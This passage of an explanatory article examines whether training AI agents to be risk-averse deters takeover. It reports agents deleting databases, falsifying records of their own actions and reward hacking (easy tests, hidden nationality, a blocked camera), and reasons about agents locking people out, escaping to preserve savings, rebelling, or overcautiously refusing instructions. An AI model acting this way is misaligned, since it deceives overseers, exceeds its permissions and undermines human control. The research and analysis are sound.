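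The agents' motives are uncertain as well. When its user asked what had gone wrong after the deletion, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what caused its behaviour. The PocketOS "confession" may be unreliable for the same reason, and The Verge advises readers to be sceptical of it.

The Hugging Face records are better because they include what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They caught Sol making errors and often adopting the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own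 actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

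## Whether the preference deters drastic actions

None of the incidents so far was an attempt to permanently take control from people, so the claim that a preference for fewer uncertain steps would prevent such an attempt has to rest on arguments and a few experiments.

The hopeful argument is that preferring plans with fewer uncertain steps would deter an AI from trying to take over. To succeed, it would have to copy itself to computers its developers don't control, pay for them, avoid detection, and hold out against everyone who tried to switch it off. Each of these takes several steps that can fail, so an agent with this preference should do its job instead.

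Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works 98% of the time. The preference is therefore the strongest deterrent for agents that are too unreliable to be very dangerous, and it deters agents less as developers make them better at long tasks. It also deters agents less if they can retry failed steps. An agent with 95% accuracy per step that notices four in five of its failures and retries those steps once would succeed 79% of the time, though a failed step in a takeover often alerts somebody and prevents a second try.

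The size of the prize is a bigger problem. An agent that counts the chance of success twice values a 36% chance of takeover at 13% of the prize instead of 36%. A prize 2.8 times as large cancels this extra caution, and control of the world is worth far more than 2.8 times an office agent's usual reward. A fixed penalty of €20 per uncertain step adds up to only €400 over 20 steps, which is tiny by comparison. A hard limit of five uncertain steps would work however large the prize, but it would also forbid most long jobs. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right might also not count them as uncertain, so the limit would not apply.

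### Certainty through control

An agent that wants certainty can also get it by controlling its surroundings. Kaj Sotala's *Simplifying the environment* (2016) argued that agents with almost any goal have a reason to make their surroundings simpler and more predictable. Other agents, including people, are among the hardest things to predict.

Suppose each of the ten steps in the duplicate hunt works only 95% of the time because colleagues keep moving files. The agent could first lock everyone else out of the drive. If every step, including the lockout, is then 99.9% reliable, the eleven-step plan succeeds 99% of the time instead of 60%, and it has no step that anyone would call uncertain. An agent that prefers fewer uncertain steps would therefore favour the lockout, although nobody asked for it.

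The same preference can also favor takeover. Suppose an agent's goal needs 200 steps, each 99% likely to work because people might interfere. The agent would reach the goal 13% of the time. If it could first gain full control in 20 steps, each 95% likely to work, and everything afterwards were certain, it would reach the goal 36% of the time. Takeover would then be the plan with fewer uncertain steps. For a ten-step job, takeover would involve more uncertain steps than doing the job directly, so the argument that the preference deters takeover is much stronger for agents with small, finite tasks than for agents with distant goals.

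The discussion of Gallow's draft raised a similar worry about the bias towards leaving less to chance, since removing other agents leaves less to chance. Gallow explained there that "bias" means only a probability above 1/N, so an agent with random goals might be slightly more likely to choose control than some other act and still be very unlikely to choose it. This is somewhat reassuring about agents whose goals we know nothing about, but not about an agent that somebody has deliberately trained to want certainty.

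### Making a large prize worth little

The size of the prize stops mattering if the agent gets almost no extra value from a larger one. *Risk-Averse AIs*, a June 2026 proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs to be risk averse in resources, so that each further unit of money or compute is worth less to them than the last. Developers would then pay the AIs for their work and, after some vetting, let them spend the money on almost anything they liked. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could lose this pay by taking drastic action.

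The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how risk averse it is. With α = 0.01, $40 has a utility of 0.33, $100 has 0.63, and $394 has 0.98, and utility never exceeds 1. The AI prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, because half of 0.63 is less than 0.33.

Now suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it the $394 they have promised. The expected utilities are

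Rebel: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5000

Cooperate: 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) = 0.5001

So it cooperates, by a hair. In general, if s is the chance of a successful takeover and p the chance of payment, the smallest payment that works against an unlimited prize is

x = (1/α) × ln(p / (p − s))

This holds only if p is larger than s. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 spread over time comes to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want nearly the whole universe.

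The table applies the formula to the 20-step takeover, assuming that the AI is 99% sure people will pay.

| Success rate per step | Takeover succeeds | Payment needed with α = 0.01 | Share of the universe a risk-neutral AI would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | $13 | 12% |
| 95% | 36% | $45 | 36% |
| 99% | 82% | $175 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 98% | $461 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

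This deterrent also weakens as AIs become more capable, but only late. The payment needed to deter takeover stays tiny until the AI is more likely to succeed at takeover than to be paid, and then no payment is enough. Developers can postpone that point by being more trustworthy, but this wouldn't strengthen a penalty on uncertain steps. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that extremely powerful AIs may be past that point, and suggests that the work of earlier AIs could help align them.

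The AI doesn't have to be very risk averse. With α = 0.000001, it is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is nearly risk-neutral about small bets. If cooperating had a 51% chance of success and the alternative had a 50% chance, buying its cooperation would cost $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable AI.

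With this function, the AI's choices between bets don't depend on how much money it already has, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. It also makes training easier, because a developer can tell which choice is right without knowing how much money the AI thinks it has.

Risk aversion in resources doesn't depend on how many uncertain steps a plan has, though it is easy to confuse with a preference for fewer such steps because both count against a long gamble. An AI with α = 0.01 would carry out a 50-step plan for its pay if the plan was likely enough to work, and the company could pay it to take risks with the company's money. Hedge funds do this with traders who are cautious about their own savings.

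### Too much caution

Even if a little risk aversion is good, *Risk-Averse AIs* warns against training in a lot. A very risk-averse AI could choose to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI cooperates. As α rises, $10 gets closer to being all the AI could want. The two options are equal when

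0.99 × (1 − e^(−10α)) = 0.51

which gives an α of about 0.07. (By then the utility of $394 is practically 1.) Above that, the AI steals. Offering it more money wouldn't help, because a 51% chance of payment can never be worth more than 0.51. Making the payment more certain would. If the AI were 99% sure of the $394, it would prefer cooperating at any α.

The overcautious AI behaves much like the agents that deleted databases, because it picks a quick, reliable action over one that depends on someone else. A strong enough dislike of uncertainty could make an agent less likely to attempt a takeover but more likely to do many small bad things.

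Caution can also lead directly to drastic action. This utility function falls very steeply for losses, so an AI that cared about human welfare in the same way would give up almost anything to avoid a small risk of a terrible future. It might refuse useful instructions, and in the extreme, according to *Risk-Averse AIs*, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse fates.

Paying the AI reduces the problem, because it can spend the money on making a bad future slightly less bad. If it is 50% sure that it could still do so in a catastrophe, it will obey instructions that roughly double the risk of catastrophe. If it is 90% sure, it will obey instructions that multiply the risk by about ten. But when the original risk is very low, an instruction could multiply it by a thousand, which exceeds both limits. The proposal therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk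 aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

### Would the deal hold?

Some critics think risk aversion would mostly postpone takeover attempts until they were likely to succeed, whereas a risk-neutral AI might try early, fail and give everyone a warning. Defenders answer that a risk-neutral AI wouldn't try early unless it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%. They would rather test for misalignment by giving the AI $100 to donate to a certain charity and seeing whether it spends the money on something else. This test is much safer, but governments would probably take a failed rebellion more seriously. One of the critics still thinks risk-averse AIs would be better than risk-neutral ones, if developers could choose.

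Paying an AI for its work is also hard when nobody can judge the work. If developers pay an AI for a plan to make its successor safe whenever the plan convinces them, the AI has a reason to make the plan convincing, whether or not it would work. Defenders of paying AIs would give it a salary for not misbehaving, even if nobody accepts the plan, and add a bonus years later once people know whether the plan worked. For an AI that is 51% sure of getting the bonus and could instead rebel with a 50% chance of success, a bonus five years away would have to be about $633. The bonus only works if people can eventually tell good plans from bad ones.

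If developers can buy an AI's loyalty for $394, an outsider might buy it too. The AI's bounded utility function helps prevent this. An AI that is 51% sure of getting $394 from its developers will turn down an outsider who offers it the universe, as long as it thinks the outsider is no more than 50% likely to pay. Threats are harder to guard against, because an AI desperate to avoid losses has a reason to obey whoever threatens it most credibly. But developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, so they are better placed to reward it for reporting a threat.

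The argument from control also applies here, because people are unpredictable and a successful takeover would remove that source of variance. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that wants paperclips and could make 1,000 more of them if it rebelled successfully. Suppose it has a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates and a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels. Without any variance, it needs a payment worth 392.95 paperclips to cooperate. If every outcome except successful takeover has variance, the payment rises to at most 393.18, however large the variance is. The increase is small because variance also makes a failed rebellion worse.

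Not rebelling may also be dangerous, for example if a rival AI could take over first. In another example from the same paper, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that only a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling halves that chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20% but gives the AI a 51% chance of being paid, so the chance of a catastrophe without payment is only 9.8%. A catastrophe counts for only about 2% as much if the AI has been paid, so the AI cooperates. This result depends on money being useful in the catastrophe. If a rival's takeover would wipe out whatever the AI had bought, the AI would face a 20% risk by cooperating and 10% by rebelling, and it would rebel.

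Savings give the agent more reason to worry about losses. For an AI with α = 0.01 and $1,000 in savings, losing everything would lower its utility by about 22,000 times the most that further gains could add. If the developers' mistakes had a 0.5% chance each year of wiping out its savings, the chance over 20 years would be almost 10%, and an escape with a 5% risk of failure would start to look safer than staying. Defenders reply that such an AI cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars, which it will very probably earn long before any disaster. This reply is convincing for an AI that heavily discounts the future or spends its pay as it earns it, but less convincing for one that saves patiently.

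### From small bets to enormous ones

This assumes that developers can produce such an AI. They can train it only on small bets that are safe to lose, but the bet that matters is far larger. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small bets carries over to larger ones.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it at "astronomical" stakes. For example, they told the model in the prompt that a prize of $10⁷⁰ stood for 10⁶⁰ times what $10 billion can buy today. Each question included an option called Cooperate, which was the best choice for an agent with α = 0.01, and one called Rebel, which had a higher expected value but a lower chance of paying out.

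| Training on small bets | Chose Cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Copying worked risk-averse answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

The effect spans 98 orders of magnitude and also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models. But the best versions still rebelled about 30% of the time. At that rate, an AI facing ten independent choices of this kind would cooperate in all of them less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The questions also state every probability, while an AI considering a real takeover would have to estimate them.

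In September, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They described a risk-averse character in a list of 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave the list to a model as instructions. They then trained a copy of the model to behave the same way without the list, using 960 everyday dilemmas, none in the test's format. The table shows results for the best of 12 versions of the list for each model. The last column shows scores on a test for excessive caution, where higher is better.

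| Model | Cooperates before training | After training | With the list as instructions | Excess-caution test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 60%, 55% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 79%, 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 68%, 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 82%, 62% |

The largest model became the most cooperative, but its score on the excess-caution test fell the most. It turned down every good bet that Dhoot and colleagues offered it close to the point where an agent with α = 0.01 would just accept. Training the same model on worked answers, some with ties, gave 89% cooperation and 98% on the excess-caution test, which is clearly better overall. But that method failed on Qwen3.8-27B, giving only 16% cooperation.

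Small changes in wording mattered a lot. With one version of the list, Gemma-4-31B cooperated 45% of the time when the statements were rules about what to do in a situation, and 67% when they described what kind of agent it was. The format of the question mattered even more for the Qwen models. For example, when the choice was part of a larger piece of work or required a tool call, the trained versions picked the right option 90% and 95% of the time. This may be because the multiple-choice test included instructions to think briefly and not explain calculations, while the list included an instruction to write the calculation out. A tendency that varies this much with the format is a weak safeguard when a model faces an unfamiliar choice.

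As a side effect, the training also made all four models more willing to take a smaller reward sooner. That might discourage long schemes, but it might also encourage an agent to seize whatever is immediately available.

### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent's attitude to risk can shift even if nobody trains it to. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose repeatedly between uncertain options and must stop for good once their resources run out. It shows that the threat of running out can make an agent that only maximises its expected reward act as if it were risk-averse or risk-seeking.

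Suppose an agent has three credits left, must shut down if it loses them, and values staying in operation at ten credits. A safe action earns two credits. A risky one has a 60% chance of earning ten and otherwise loses all three. The risky action earns more on average, 4.8 credits against 2. But when the value of staying in operation is included, the safe action is worth 12 credits and the risky one 10.8, so the agent chooses the safe action.

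Now suppose the agent has no credits left and needs three to keep going. A safe action earns two for certain, while a risky one has a 40% chance of earning three. The safe action earns more on average, but the agent would then certainly have to stop. The risky action is worth 0.4 × 13 = 5.2, so the agent chooses it.

The company may not share either attitude, because it can top up the agent's budget and carry on. Jarne Ornia and colleagues treat this difference in exposure as a source of misalignment. The second case is the worrying one for drastic actions, because an agent about to run out of time or money has little to lose from an unauthorised shortcut, even if it was cautious an hour earlier. A developer who relies on caution should therefore avoid making the agent's survival depend on the result of its current job.

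### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also try to keep an agent from learning harmful chains of actions. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a series of actions that earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

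Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows:

credit = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. MONA cuts off the later rewards and adds the judgement of an overseer:

credit = rₜ + approval of the action at step t

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, looks ahead and judges whether the action seems a good idea. The agent gets no credit for how things turn out.

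Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its own summary. The rewards favoured decisions that depended on nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to hide that information in the summary. In the third, an agent on a grid was supposed to push only one box into a hole, in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA largely prevented all three hacks.

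The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack for MONA to work. Blocking the camera brings a reward only several moves later, so under MONA the agent gets nothing for it unless the overseer happens to approve. The agents that searched Hugging Face for scoring records were also following a multi-step plan whose benefit would come only at the end.

The protection also keeps the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as submitting a flag the agent has guessed. If the overseer waits to see an action's outcome before approving it, the agent again has an incentive to plan hacks.

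MONA limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking, which is different from making the agent prefer short plans. An agent trained this way could carry out all ten steps of the duplicate hunt if the overseer approved each one. An agent that prefers short plans but is rewarded at the end for free space would learn to delete the old files. Planners with short lookahead ignore late harm as well as late reward, but under MONA the overseer can still take late harm into account.

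MONA's protection also doesn't depend on how likely a plan is to succeed. The early steps of a 20-step hack get no more credit if the hack is 99.9% reliable than if it almost always fails, so the protection, unlike the takeover argument, doesn't weaken as agents become more reliable. But MONA affects only what the agent learns during this training. A model that picked up a distant goal elsewhere could still plan for it, and the experiments, which used two-step tasks and a small grid, didn't test that.
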